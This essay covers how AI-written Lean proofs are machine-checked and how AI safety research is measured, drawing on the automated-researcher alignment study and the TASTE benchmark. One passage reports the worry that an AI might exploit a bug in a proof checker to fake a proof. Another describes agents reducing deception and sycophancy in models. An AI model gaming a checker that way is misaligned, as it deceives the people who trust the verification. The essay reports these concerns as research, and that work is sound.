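Formal proofs used to take so long to write that few people bothered. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days for a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

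On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. But the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

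Nobody had to read the 17 million lines for this. The communities relied on four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis. It is part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
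- Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of the checks as they finished. All 175,187 parts of the code compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI tool from Anthropic, but readers do not have to trust the tool because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

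Whether a proof passes these checks depends on whether every step follows, not on how elegant it is. By contrast, when a human reviews a legal memo or a medical answer, good presentation can hide an error.

### What people still have to check

The computer confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but that may not be the statement people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Someone writing this in Lean could easily state it for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean counts zero as one of them. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

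This slip would soon be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the code required n to be a multiple of four, Lean would accept a proof of the case that Fermat settled, and a careless reader might announce it as a proof of the whole theorem.

People can check a short statement easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to a post on Xena, about 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the theorem's statement, and the post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. The best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that the AI proved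 it, since most mistakes in the definitions would have made the statement false.

The Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes leaves out the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The advertised result of one paper was a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the code covered only a corollary. Readers who noticed only that the paper came with Lean code would have wrongly concluded that the proof of the conjecture had been formally checked.

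People also have to trust the checker. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that AI models became very good at finding software bugs that year, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless asked to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

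Formal mathematics therefore still needs human judgment, but for much less of the work. People have to understand the statement, the definitions behind it and a few checking programs, which they can reuse for other proofs. The remaining millions of lines don't have to be readable.

### Safety research with a measurable result

AI safety research rarely produces anything that a computer can prove, but some of its results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten unwanted behaviours to reduce in small models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and kept improving them for up to 48 hours.

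Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and an agent's score depended on how much of the possible improvement it achieved on each:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. An agent that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. If any benchmark failed to improve, the score was zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one benchmark for each behaviour from the agents.

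The agents' top methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The improvements also held for models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark to work on, their methods did not generalize, so the variety of measures mattered.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, so those comparisons were easy to win.

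Chen and colleagues describe the setting as one where "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". That is slightly overstated, because AI models, which have their own biases, graded the answers on some of the benchmarks. People also chose the benchmarks, and an agent can only reduce the kind of deception that a benchmark detects. Still, benchmarks are a much more reliable test than asking people which method sounds best.

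### Choosing between research proposals

Much of safety research has no benchmark to improve. Someone has to decide which questions are worth months of work, often based on risks from AI systems that do not exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can make these choices as experienced researchers do. The test has 92 pairs drawn from 50 AI-written research proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that a researcher preferred.

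The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match them 77% of the time. The test had so few pairs that each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 was barely above chance and the other models were indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

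Fable 5's mistakes followed a pattern. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, well below chance. In those pairs both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although the researchers had told them not to focus on that. Like the readers of poetry, the model apparently detected a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, at least by the researchers' standard.

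### What the expert labels rest on

That standard is unreliable. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals. Before they discussed the proposals, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time, about as often as two general readers agreed on a passage of prose.

Baig and colleagues raised this figure by having pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements, with the option to change their scores, and then by dropping some of the judgments. Agreement rose to 68% when they kept only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about after the discussion. It reached the final 77% when they then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. An alternative calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

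The comparison was always with researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, so persuading a discussion partner was not enough. But the final label in each pair is one researcher's opinion, and the benchmark contains only the cases that seemed clearest. On the many proposals it leaves out, the experts may be little better than the models at predicting one another.

The 77% also measures agreement, not accuracy. If every pair had a right answer and researchers made independent mistakes, 77% agreement would mean each was correct about 87% of the time. But if they all shared a mistaken belief about which techniques work, they could agree just as often and be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones succeeded.

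They also had only 90 minutes for the first reading of 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Two other studies compare research judgment with something other than the evaluator's opinion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up similar topics but rarely arrived at the same specific approaches. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The experts evidently judged more than the presentation, but "expected success" is still a prediction, and what researchers chose to publish may not be what they should have worked on.

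*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored AI models on experimental results instead. Each model received a fixed research problem and designed a series of experiments, which a separate AI programmer carried out. The score depended on how good the solution was and how much computing it took. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This shows that AI can have good research judgment when experimental results are the standard. It is consistent with the poor scores on *TASTE*, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem.

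Getting results for whole proposals is much more expensive. The proposals in *TASTE* were modeled on human proposals meant to take four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. Running all 50 at that scale could cost $3 million for computing, not counting salaries. Even then, an experiment on today's models might not show whether a safety method will work on much more capable ones.

Planted errors could test part of this judgment for far less. An experimenter could remove the control group from a sound proposal, or let its test data leak into training, and see whether researchers and AI models notice. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the researchers' disagreements to one of them misreading a proposal, so even the researchers would probably miss some of these flaws. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize or how future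 AI would behave, and planted errors can't test those because no one yet knows which expectation is wrong.
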